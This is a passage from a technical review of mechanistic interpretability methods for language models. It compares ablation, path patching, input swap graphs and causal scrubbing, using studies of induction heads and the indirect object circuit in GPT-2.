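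Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, using averages over altered prompts from the task they were testing. Their main conclusion held. The gaps for heads and blocks rose to 1.6 and 6.9 points, and those for neurons to 36.1 and 30.7. One likely reason for the larger neuron gaps is that these averages preserve what the prompts share, such as their format, so mean ablation does less general damage than zero ablation. The change was much larger in some cases, such as the RelP neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B, where changing only the replacement value raised the gap from 17.9 to 29.3 points.

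## What does path patching show when mechanisms nest?

Path patching changes only what travels along chosen routes through the network, whereas an ablation changes everything a component passes on. It can test, for example, whether a particular word affects where an induction head attends or what it copies. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in their work on indirect objects, and *APP* (2025) lists it among the most widely used ways of finding circuits.

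### A separate input for each path

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned the technique into a general test. A hypothesis divides the paths from input to output into important and unimportant ones. The researcher runs the important paths on the reference input, x_r, which is the text on which they want to explain the model's behaviour, and the unimportant paths on a counterfactual input, x_c. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be the same as when every path receives x_r.

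The difficulty is that paths share components. Suppose a network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and each adds its output to the residual stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The output of f₀ goes both to f₁ and straight to the end. To test whether f₁ uses it, the researcher has to change it on the first route and leave it alone on the second. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this by copying every shared part until each path has an input of its own:

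G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs equal x, this is the original network. The path through f₀ and then f₁ starts at x₃, so the researcher sets x₃ to x_c and the other three to x_r. If the network's output changes, f₁ was using f₀'s output.

All the paths that a hypothesis treats as unimportant receive the same counterfactual input, x_c, so any two that normally cancel each other out will still do so. If each path received a different counterfactual, later layers could receive combinations that no text would produce.

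The results need a measure of distance, δ, such as the absolute difference in loss. If G_H is the output under hypothesis H, the average unexplained effect and the average total effect are

AUE(H) = mean of δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))

ATE = mean of δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))

and the proportion explained is 1 − AUE(H)/ATE. It is 100% when the important paths reproduce the model's behaviour on every example, and 0% when the hypothesis does no better than the claim that no path matters. It can also be negative.

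The unexplained effect is the average of the distances measured on each example. If patching raises the loss by 0.3 on one example and lowers it by 0.3 on another, the unexplained effect is 0.3, even though the average loss has not changed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the faithfulness measure in the original study of indirect objects lets such errors cancel. But any average can hide rare failures. If near matches like "kitten" make up 1% of the text, an account that fails on all of them may still score well.

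*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two circuits that patching whole components may not distinguish. In one, component A affects the output through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and strengthens or cancels it, as head 10.7 does with the name movers. Patching the direct path from A to the output distinguishes the two, because it has an effect only in the second.

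### The counterfactual determines the question

This example again uses the invented similarity head and the exact-match head, on "the cat purred, the train stopped, the cat". The table shows how much the preference for "purred" falls from 0.987 under different counterfactuals. It assumes that "kitten", like "cat", has a similarity of 1 with itself.

| Change in the counterfactual text | What receives the counterfactual | Similarity head | Exact-match head |
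|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" for the earlier "cat" | Path from the earlier word | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| "kitten" for the earlier "cat" | Path from the earlier word | 0.023 | 0.987 |
| "kitten" for both | All paths into the head | 0 | 0 |
| "kitten" for both | Path from the earlier word | 0.023 | 0.987 |

As with ablation, the "kitten" text separates the two heads. But a researcher who tried only this word might conclude that the similarity head does nothing, when it treats "cat" and "kitten" almost alike. A null result from path patching can mean either that a component is idle or that it does not distinguish the two inputs. A more distant counterfactual, such as "lamp", is needed to tell which.

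The last two rows use the same pair of texts. When the whole head receives the counterfactual, the current word and the earlier word both become "kitten", so they still match and neither head shows any effect. When only the path from the earlier word receives it, the head compares "cat" with "kitten", and the difference between the heads reappears.

Researchers need to report the total effect as well as the proportion explained, because the proportion alone would hide this difference. With "kitten" as the counterfactual, the similarity head's total effect is only 0.023. The hypothesis that the path from the earlier word is important explains 100% of that effect, and also 100% of the exact-match head's 0.987.

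Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a null result of this kind in GPT-2 small. They used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number up to 100, which the model usually continues with another number. They compared two changes to heads 5.6 and 6.1, one that supplied activations from a prompt with a different number and one that added random noise to the representation of N. The table gives the probability that the model continues with a number, which is 88.1% in the intact model.

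| Heads changed | Different number | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| 6.1 | 88.3% | 83.9% |
| All heads | 88.1% | 26.9% |

They suggest that the two heads help the model recognise that N is a number, whichever number it is. The results fit this, but noise can also disrupt the model by pushing activations outside their normal range. Replacing N with an ordinary word would be a cleaner test.

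As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, patching traces only what differs between two prompts. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, patching finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that identify political leaders in general. Patching can therefore easily miss a general mechanism, because both prompts may engage that mechanism in the same way. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) fixes the counterfactual for every input in advance, because the counterfactual "defines the task to a large extent".

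Other experiments show that the choice of corrupted or contrasting prompts can greatly change the result. Earlier researchers had corrupted prompts with random noise and concluded that certain MLP layers were especially important for recalling facts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), a clear peak around layer 16 disappeared when other tokens replaced the noise. *CircuitSteer* (2026) varied only the contrasting prompts given to a circuit-discovery method for Gemma-2-2B. In a toxicity task, switching to random web text produced a circuit whose edges had an overlap of just 0.07 with the original's, although steering the model with either circuit had similar effects. In a sycophancy task, the method found nothing useful when the contrasting prompts lacked the multiple-choice format of the originals.

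In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) made a comparison similar to the one between "kitten" and "lamp". They studied ESM-3, a model that predicts hidden amino acids in proteins, on sequences in which a segment occurs twice. One counterfactual replaced every amino acid in the copy containing the answer with its most likely evolutionary substitute, and another used the least likely substitutes. Both harmed the model's predictions about equally.

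The counterfactuals also replaced the amino acid that the model had to copy, so this result doesn't establish that ESM-3 needs exact matches. In one example, the right answer is valine and the similar substitute is isoleucine. A head that matched by similarity could have found the right position and copied isoleucine. Patching only the paths that determine where the head attends would distinguish a failure to match from a successful match that copied the wrong amino acid.

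Pomerants and colleagues then used four kinds of counterfactual to search for circuits. For approximate repeats, the similar substitutes gave the smallest circuit, and most of its components also appeared in the other three circuits. They conclude that the choice of counterfactual affects a circuit's size more than the mechanism it reveals. However, they kept only sequences in which the counterfactual changed the model's prediction. This ensures there is an effect to trace, but it may remove cases in which the model treats the original and the substitute alike, and those cases are the most useful for detecting similarity matching.

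The patches so far have replaced a component's original output with its output on the counterfactual text. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by running the model on the counterfactual text and restoring one component's original output. This helps detect parallel mechanisms, because removing one may have little effect while the other still works. If a network with both invented heads reads the text with "lamp", restoring either head's original output raises the preference for "purred" from 0 to 0.987, so the test detects both. However, when a behaviour needs two components together, restoring only one may have no effect.

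### How much does the two-head account explain?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction on ordinary text. Their model, trained on web pages, had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. They identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They measured how much of the induction heads' effect on the loss the account explained, using the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 passages.

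Unimportant paths through the two induction heads received input from a different, randomly chosen passage, while everything outside these heads ran normally. When all the paths through the heads received the other passage, the average absolute change in loss was 0.702 per token, which served as the 0% mark. Later tests gave the heads progressively more information about the original text.

| Account | What the induction heads receive from the original text | Proportion explained |
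|---|---|---|
| Two-head | The current token, the token to copy, and the output of the previous-token head | 28.2% |
| Positional | Much the same tokens, but also by way of the other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Long induction | The last three tokens at the current position and the three before the token to copy | 55.2% |
| Final | For one head, also the token to copy when it decides where to attend | 73.5% |

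The two-head account did better when its parts were tested separately. Restricting only what the heads copied explained 64.1%, restricting only the query 48.7%, and restricting only the key about 53%. The errors accumulated when all three restrictions were imposed together.

The first improvement, from 28.2% to 48.6%, is consistent with the standard account, in which an induction head compares the current token with the one before each earlier position. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they pass on a second, transformed copy of the token there. The induction heads evidently use this copy as well as the original. The low initial score therefore partly reflects a mistake about which paths carry token information to the induction heads.

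Long induction is a better candidate for containment. A rule that compares several tokens also covers cases where only the last one matches, so one-token induction could be a special case. This would fit the graded weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues found in small models. But the gain was only 6.6 points, and it doesn't show more than that information from the earlier tokens helps. The heads might compare these tokens one by one, or use them to recognise a topic.

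For the last improvement, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at where the patched model did worse than the original. One of the induction heads seemed to help with names that had already appeared, even when the preceding words did not match. In this behaviour, which they call "parroting", the head attends to tokens of a kind that often recur, such as proper nouns, and copies them. Results on separate subsets support the distinction, since the long-induction account explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on uncommon tokens that had occurred before.

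If they are right, the head always copies but has two ways of choosing what to copy. Induction would then be a special case of a broader mechanism, "copies earlier tokens", only in terms of what the head writes, because no single rule would cover where it reads in both behaviours.

The percentages need some caution, because giving the heads more of the original text usually brings them closer to their normal behaviour, whether or not the explanation for the added paths is correct. Adding the same number of randomly chosen paths would show how much of each gain comes from this effect. A high score also shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient on the tested data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components whose majority vote determines the outcome. Any majority explains the outcome completely, so a hypothesis can score 100% while leaving out almost half of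 the components.

None of these scores shows whether the heads match exactly or by similarity. The similarity head and the exact-match head receive the same information through the same paths, so a hypothesis that names those paths scores 100% for both. The random passages used as counterfactuals would seldom distinguish the two heads, because most of their words are unrelated to the originals, as "lamp" is to "cat". Path patching locates the information a head uses but doesn't show what the head computes from it. Causal scrubbing, of which path patching is a simpler special case, can also test claims about what the head computes, and a related scrubbing study of a two-layer model did so.

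### Swapping many inputs

The comparison between "kitten" and "lamp" works because someone thought to try both words. In 2023, Variengien, working at the AI company Conjecture, proposed input swap graphs, which make such comparisons systematically. For a component C and every pair of inputs x and y in a dataset, the researcher runs the model on x but gives C its value on y, and measures

w(x, y) = D(M(x), M(x; C ← C(y)))

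where M is the model's output and D is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Inputs that can replace each other with little change form clusters, and the researcher then looks for what the members of a cluster have in common. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so in practice a dataset can contain about a hundred.

For the invented heads, the inputs could be three texts whose earlier word is "cat", "kitten" or "lamp". In the similarity head's graph, "cat" and "kitten" cluster together because exchanging them changes the preference by only 0.023. In the exact-match head's graph, "kitten" clusters with "lamp" because the head responds to neither.

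Variengien tried the method on GPT-2 small with indirect object sentences. For name mover head 9.9, the clusters corresponded closely to the indirect object's name. For head 9.7, a weak backup head, they corresponded to the subject's gender. Nobody had proposed that this head encoded gender, which has no obvious use in the task, so a researcher who tested only expected features would probably have missed it.

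The method still depends on the dataset. All the inputs were indirect object sentences, so we can't tell from the clusters whether head 9.9 copies other names too. Wang and colleagues found that it does by examining its output weights.

A link between two inputs also doesn't prove that the component represents them identically. Variengien gives the example of a program that adds two numbers and outputs only whether the sum is odd or even. Replacing a sum of 3 with 7 changes the value the component stores but not the program's output. The similarity head with a multiplier of 50 could be misread in the same way, since swapping "cat" and "kitten" would have no visible effect unless the text contained both words. Variengien recommends measuring the model's full predictions, which makes such coincidences less likely, and using datasets in which each feature takes only a few values.

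In three larger models, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, the clusters were less distinct, and many components matched none of the eight features that Variengien considered. The clusters still supported some predictions about behaviour. In GPT-2 small, exchanging inputs between clusters for the heads that carry information about the subject changed the logit difference from 3.8 to −2.9, so the model strongly preferred the wrong name. Similar exchanges made two of the larger models prefer the wrong name, though less strongly.

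*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) applies the idea to components instead of inputs. It swaps the weights of two attention heads and treats the heads as similar if the model's behaviour hardly changes. By this measure, name movers were more similar to one another than to other heads. This test also depends on the dataset, and would not distinguish the two invented heads unless the dataset included a near match such as "kitten".

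### Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

More recent graphs test a specific explanation. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) links two inputs if swapping a component's value between them gives the answers the explanation predicts, which may differ from the original answers. The paper then assigns different explanations to different inputs. In a version of GPT-2 small trained on 64 logic problems, single explanations worked perfectly on at most half of the inputs, while one combination did so on 75%. Some improvement is unsurprising, because a combination can fit more cases than any of its parts.

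Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the graph to find where one explanation works, then check whether that boundary predicts where it works on new inputs. They look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs can be swapped in both directions with the predicted results. In one clear case of containment, they trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a place in layer 7 that seemed to carry the final answer, because 78% of swaps gave the predicted result.

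The explanation worked on inputs where "A and B" was false because the answer to those inputs is the same as C, and the place in layer 7 carries only C. Suppose a researcher copies the value there from an input where A and B are true and C is false. The correct answer to that input is "true", but the copied value is "false", so the swap fails if "A and B" is false in the receiving input. The original description was too broad, the opposite of the mistake about golden retrievers. The graph showed which inputs had made that description look right.

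Li and colleagues also studied entity binding in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt listed ten groups, such as a person, a container and a drink, and asked about one of them. They tested whether the model finds the answer by the group's position in the list. Swaps gave the predicted answer for only 24% of pairs, but the explanation worked well for the first three groups and the last one. When they used this pattern to select new inputs, 90% of swaps gave the predicted answer. The model may therefore use position near the ends of the list and rely on something else in the middle.

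Success within a group can also be trivial. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues examined directions meant to encode a city's main language. They found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities in which about 98% of swaps worked, but swaps between languages mostly failed. When both cities have the same language, the explanation predicts no change, so directions with no effect would also pass. The logic task is a stronger test because C, and therefore the predicted answer, varies among the inputs where the explanation works.

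## What does causal scrubbing show when mechanisms nest?

Causal scrubbing can test whether a head matches "kitten" to "cat", because an explanation must first specify which inputs are equivalent for a component. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the method in 2022.

### The procedure

An explanation has three parts. G is the model's computation, drawn as a graph. I is a simpler graph of what the model supposedly computes, and c matches each node of I with a node of G. Each node n of I sorts the inputs into classes, with x and y in the same class if

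n(x) = n(y)

Suppose a model receives three numbers, and we hypothesise that it reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3, with component A checking the first number, component B checking the second, and the third having no effect. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one input should be able to replace its activation on the other.

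Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows, all in the same run:

1. Choose a random input as the reference and start at the model's output.
2. For each important component that feeds into the current one, draw a random input from the reference's class. This becomes the reference for that component.
3. For the components that the explanation calls unimportant, draw one input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
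4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each important component, working back to the input.

A single run can therefore combine activations from many inputs. The researcher then measures

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_model)

where L_model is the model's normal average loss and L_scrubbed is its average loss after the swaps. The baseline depends on the study. One option is to shuffle the right answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the swaps did no harm on average. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* warns that the score isn't a true fraction, since it can be negative or exceed 100%.

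The appendix also explains why the method uses activations from other inputs instead of zeros. A model might normally rely on components M1 and M2 but use M3 if M2's output is missing. Replacing M2's output with zero activates M3, so M2 appears to do nothing. Replacing it with M2's output on another input does not activate M3 and gives the model the wrong information, which reveals that M2 matters. *Position* (2026) lists among the assumptions behind activation patching that no such backups are activated.

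### What two induction heads use

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. The researchers identified two induction heads in the second layer from their attention patterns. They tested the heads on web text, only after tokens where exact induction usually predicts the next token better than word-pair frequencies do. Replacing both heads' outputs with their outputs on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the researchers measured how much of this 0.053 increase each explanation recovered.

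They began with the standard two-head circuit, in which the current token and the token to copy reach the induction heads directly, and only the previous-token head determines the keys. When they tested the claims separately, the one about what the heads copy recovered 90%, the one about the keys 79% and the one about the queries 51%. All three together recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

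| Account | What the induction heads can also use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | – | 35% |
| Refinement 1 | The other first-layer heads, but only through their average attention patterns | 62% |
| Refinement 2 | The last three tokens at each of the two positions they compare | 76% |
| Refinement 3 | The full output of four first-layer heads, for queries and keys | 91% |
| Refinement 4 | For queries, three of those heads as if each attended only to the current token | 86% |

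The last two refinements concern first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. For example, at the last "Democratic" in a text, such a head also attends to every earlier "Democratic". This doesn't change the head's output, because every copy has the same vector in the first layer. But the first two refinements took attention patterns from another text, where "Democratic" may not occur in the same places.

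Refinement 3 avoided the problem by letting these heads and the previous-token head run normally. This recovered 91% of the loss but did not explain what the heads contribute. Refinement 4 specified their contribution by keeping what the three heads would output if they attended only to the current token, and taking the rest of their output from another text. It treated the keys as refinement 2 did.

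The researchers preferred the 86% account because it is more specific and allows more drastic swaps. Choosing by score alone would favour vague explanations, since one that allows no swaps always recovers 100%. More specific claims usually recover less. In a model that checks whether brackets balance, two combinations of claims recovered 88% and 84%, but all the claims together recovered 72%.

A further refinement accounted for positions where the previous-token head sometimes attends elsewhere. In "I've", for example, it tends to skip the apostrophe and attend to "I". The researchers listed several such cases, labelled every position typical or atypical, and swapped the head's attention patterns only between positions with the same label. This raised the score from 86% to 89%, even though the atypical positions differ from one another.

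Most of these accounts concern which information reaches the heads, like the path-patching accounts that scored between 28% and 74%. None sorts texts by whether the earlier word is an exact match, a near match or unrelated. The researchers did see one sign of matching by meaning, when the first-layer head that attends to copies of "Democratic" also attended from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party".

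They thought this might be related to "soft induction", which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a model expecting tokens like B after tokens like A, once it has seen A followed by B. One attention pattern is weak evidence, particularly as the head isn't one of the two induction heads. Chan and colleagues add that the dataset determines whether an explanation covers soft induction at all. In this study, the researchers selected tokens after which exact induction helps, so their results provide little evidence about near matches.

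### Scrubbing the cat–kitten head

A direct test on the invented heads could use the text "the ___ purred, the train stopped, the cat", with "cat", "kitten" or "lamp" in the blank. Under the explanation "only exact matches count", the texts with "cat" form one class and all the others form another.

If the dataset contains only exact matches and unrelated words, the false explanation of the similarity head passes perfectly because no text contradicts it. The head's preference for "purred" is 0.987 on every text in the first class and 0 on every text in the second, so swapping texts within a class changes nothing.

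We now add as many near matches as there are unmatched texts. The explanation pools the two kinds, so a "kitten" text receives the head's output from another near match half the time and from an unmatched text otherwise. The text's average preference falls from 0.964 to 0.482. The table compares this explanation with a more general one, which pools near matches with an equal number of exact matches.

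| Explanation | Earlier word | Similarity head | Exact-match head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only exact matches count | cat | 0.987 → 0.987 | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| | kitten | 0.964 → 0.482 | 0 → 0 |
| | lamp | 0 → 0.482 | 0 → 0 |
| Exact and near matches count alike | cat | 0.987 → 0.975 | 0.987 → 0.493 |
| | kitten | 0.964 → 0.975 | 0 → 0.493 |
| | lamp | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Each head passes the test of its own description (the similarity head almost exactly) and fails the other's. The failure shows only because the table lists each kind of text separately. Under the first explanation, the similarity head's preference falls by 0.482 on near matches and rises by the same amount on unmatched texts, so its average over both does not change.

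The average loss would reveal the failure if the two kinds of text continued differently. Suppose "purred" always comes next in the near matches, while "purred" and "stopped" are equally common in the unmatched texts. If we treat the head's attention weights as the model's probabilities, the swaps raise the average loss on these texts from 0.36 to 0.86. About two thirds of the increase comes from unmatched texts, where the swaps sometimes lead the model to give "purred" a high probability when the correct word is "stopped".

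The general explanation isn't quite right either. In "the kitten purred, the cat hissed, the cat", the similarity head favours "hissed" by 0.46. If the head treated exact and near matches the same, swapping the keys at "purred" and "hissed" would have no effect, but it reverses the preference. The head's measure of similarity is graded, and standard causal scrubbing handles graded features badly because it swaps only between inputs with exactly equal values. Redwood Research experimented with a version that gives different swaps different probabilities, but some conceptual problems remained.

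### Why a narrow explanation can pass too easily

Suppose a broad explanation sorts inputs into large classes, and a finer one divides those classes further. Write M(x; C ← C(y)) for the model's output on x when component C takes its value on y. The broad explanation passes exactly if

M(x; C ← C(y)) = M(x) for all x and y in the same broad class.

If swapping within the broad classes changes no output, swapping within the fine classes changes none either, because any two inputs in the same fine class are also in the same broad class. The same holds for swapping many components at once, because the broad explanation allows every combination that the fine one allows.

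For example, a researcher might believe that exact matches have their own mechanism and sort texts into three classes: exact match, near match and no match. Any head that passes with exact and near matches pooled will also pass with them separated, even if it doesn't distinguish between them. If every text has its own class, no real swap is possible and every model passes. A pass therefore can't show that exact matches have their own mechanism. For the same reason, the general claim needs its own test, with exact and near matches in one class.

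Whether an explanation passes causal scrubbing depends on which inputs it groups together, not on how narrow it sounds. The explanation "only exact matches count" can fail because it groups near matches with unmatched texts, which the general explanation separates. Its classes are therefore not subdivisions of the general explanation's classes.

The result also holds approximately. If no combination of swaps within the broad classes changes any output by more than ε, then none within the finer classes does. But the result can fail for average loss, because a broad class may include swaps that lower the loss and offset those that raise it, while a finer class may keep only those that raise it.

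If the finer explanation passes and the broad one fails, the model's behaviour depends on the distinction between the merged classes. That doesn't establish separate mechanisms. For example, the similarity head uses a single rule to distinguish "cat" from "kitten" when both are in the text.

Causal scrubbing can't detect unnecessary distinctions because it makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged. In the discussion of Redwood Research's post, a reader suggested also making swaps that should change the output. One of the researchers replied that such swaps might put the model in a state that no real input produces, so a correct explanation could fail the test.

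Interchange interventions, such as the swaps in the "(A and B) or C" task, carry this risk because they include swaps that should change the output. Barez and colleagues list interchange interventions and causal scrubbing as two popular ways to validate causal claims. Swapping in the output from a "kitten" text, which distinguished the invented heads under ablation, is also an interchange intervention.

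### How false explanations pass

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset, because they produce the same classes. This is why the claim "only exact matches count" passed when the texts included no near matches. The method also can't make a swap unless the dataset contains a suitable second input. A claim about texts with a particular name in three particular positions is untestable if the dataset contains only one such text.

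*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows that errors can also cancel out. In one example, the input is a list of digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the sum of the whole list. The model always answers 2 too high. The false explanation is that the model ignores the last number. Swapping that number has four equally likely results:

| Original last number | Replacement | Error after the swap |
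|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100%. The post recommends looking at each input's loss separately, which would reveal the errors of 0 and 4. According to the post, such cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, because swaps can then improve its answers more.

Another remedy is to compare the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's, instead of comparing average losses. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* argues against this, because an explanation would then have to account for random noise in the model as well as for its performance. Some readers objected that an explanation is incomplete if it misses real differences in output. Their objection seems right for nested mechanisms, because an average can hide failures on rare near matches.

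Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, replied that the method computes one strong prediction of an explanation, and that a false explanation can make a true prediction. Shlegeris also suggested choosing the permitted swaps that make the explanation look worst. In the example above, always replacing the last number with 1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3 and show that the explanation is false.

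*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also warns about vague explanations. The explanation "checks whether a is greater than b" passes the test even if the model compares two positive numbers by checking whether 1/a is less than 1/b. That explanation correctly describes what the model computes, but not how. In the discussion, Redwood Research's side pointed out that an explanation can be more specific. If an explanation divides a sorting algorithm into steps and the model uses a different algorithm, the test can detect the mismatch.

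The same limit applies to absorption. An explanation with a single node for "finds the right continuation" can't distinguish one similarity matcher from two parallel heads that together give the same result. To tell them apart, a researcher has to give each head its own node and state what each one contributes.

A false explanation can improve the model's score. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes a model that plays a guessing game without knowing any answers. It guesses one of two answers in easy rounds and says "I don't know" in hard ones. The false explanation is that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Half the time, the procedure therefore replaces a hard round with an easy one in which the model happened to guess the hard round's correct answer. A correct answer in a hard round is worth 10 points, so the average score in hard rounds rises from 0 to 5. The score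 rises because the procedure uses the correct answer, which the model doesn't know, to choose the replacement.

Leaving out a component that opposes the behaviour can also inflate an explanation's score. Suppose an explanation of how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John includes the name movers but not the heads that suppress copying. Scrubbing those heads removes the information they use to oppose "Mary", which can raise the score and hide that the explanation also omits something that helps produce the behaviour. The proposed solution is to let an adversary add details to the explanation and see whether the score changes much. Redwood Research has no general way to combine two explanations that divide the model's computation in incompatible ways.

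### What a middling score means

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, worried that causal scrubbing sets too high a standard for what counts as a genuine circuit. Shlegeris was unsympathetic, because an explanation that permits swapping activations also implies that the swap won't hurt the model's performance. That argument doesn't settle what to conclude when an explanation recovers only 35% or 86% of the loss.

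A few months after publication, Shlegeris no longer claimed to know whether a score of 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or that it was mostly right but lacked minor details. In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that these results had helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability, and that few researchers had built on the method, partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another participant in the discussion, however, found that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well.

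When mechanisms nest, the causes of a partial score matter more than its size. If the hypothesis that only exact matches count recovers 80% of the loss, the missing 20% might come from near matches, which would be evidence for a broader mechanism. It could equally come from an omitted path or from irregularities in the previous-token head, as in Redwood Research's study. Scoring exact, near and unmatched texts separately would help distinguish these possibilities.

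Shlegeris also proposed judging explanations by what researchers can do with them, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) provide an example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models on Python code with most weights set to zero, which makes circuits smaller and easier to read. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text to measure how deeply the list is nested.

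If that is how the model works, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as if it were not nested. Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete model, not just the isolated circuit, and it failed on longer lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on them too. The explanation predicted a mistake on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

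## Does a circuit found on narrow data hold on wider data?

Gao and colleagues used their account of a bracket circuit to correctly predict a model failure on lists longer than those used to find the circuit. Many circuit studies test a circuit only on prompts similar to those used to find it, which leaves open whether the model uses it for anything else.

### Two tasks that share most of their heads

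Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect object task with one about coloured objects. A prompt in the second task might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. These different-looking tasks both require the model to choose one of several candidates in the prompt and copy it.

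Merullo and colleagues applied path patching to GPT-2 medium on two tasks, one answered with a name and the other with a colour, and kept the top 2% of heads for each. The two circuits had 32 heads between them, and 25 (78%) belonged to both. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred before, and mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ in what happens between these steps. For names, three inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name, and one more head lowers that name's logit directly. For colours, three "content gatherer" heads pass the movers information about which object the question refers to. When the researchers stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what a random choice among the three colours would give.

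The 78% overlap depends on the cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to quantify it. Shared heads may also do different things in different tasks, as the small specificity gaps between circuits suggested. An intervention gives better evidence that these heads do the same thing in both tasks.

GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three listed colours, but it picks the right one only about half the time. The inhibition heads are active in this task, but they attend to all the colours without favouring the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 81.5%. Redirecting the head that lowers logits in the same way raised accuracy to 78.1%, and redirecting all four heads together raised it to 93.7%.

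Much of this gain is unsurprising, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The mover heads' response is more informative, because nobody altered them directly. After the inhibition heads were changed, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The account of the indirect object circuit predicts both changes.

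The experiment shows that the inhibition heads can steer copying away from a colour as well as from a repeated name, so a description that mentions only repeated names is probably too narrow. But the unaltered model doesn't use them this way in the colour task.

### A circuit that works where its algorithm should fail

Researchers can also identify the right heads and still be wrong about the algorithm. In the standard account of the indirect object task, GPT-2 small finds the names in the prompt, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left. If a prompt introduces Mary and John, mentions that Mary was on the phone, and ends with "John gave a drink to", both names occur twice, so the algorithm would discard both. Rai and colleagues tested variants like this, and GPT-2 small got 68.4% of them right, compared with about 99% on the usual prompts and the 50% expected from guessing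 between the two names.

Other researchers ran the published circuit alone on such prompts, and it still favoured the right name. They call the reason "S2 hacking". S2 is the second mention of the subject, here the "John" in "John gave". Wang and colleagues' circuit includes the repetition-detecting heads at S2 only, so the test replaces these heads' output with an average at every other position. The isolated circuit therefore detects that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, and it steers the movers only away from "John".

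Part of the circuit's success therefore comes from the way researchers isolate it. In the intact model, the same heads operate at the second "Mary" and can signal that repetition too, which may be why the model does worse on these prompts. When the researchers searched for a circuit on the new prompts, they found all the original heads and some additional connections. The list of components generalized to the wider data better than the three-step algorithm did.

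An average can hide failures even on the original kind of prompt. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports results for all roughly nine million prompts that fit one set of the original templates and names. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of them. The failures depended on the names, and "Lisa" was a particular problem. An explanation of the average logit difference doesn't have to account for these failures.

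### Transfer in one direction

In the larger comparison by Rai and colleagues, only one circuit of a pair transferred in 86 of the 136 pairs. They compared how well two circuits work on the same variant j, the one found there (C_j) and the one found on variant i (C_i):

shortfall = F(C_j on j) − F(C_i on j)

F is faithfulness, and C_i fails to transfer if the shortfall is larger than random variation between prompts would explain. The results differed between tasks.

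| Task | Both transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Entity binding accounts for about three quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In the repeated sequences, the model continues a list of names that appeared earlier, and the variants differ in how far back it must look to identify the next name. All nine of these pairs transferred both ways, which fits a single induction mechanism that handles both shorter and longer matches.

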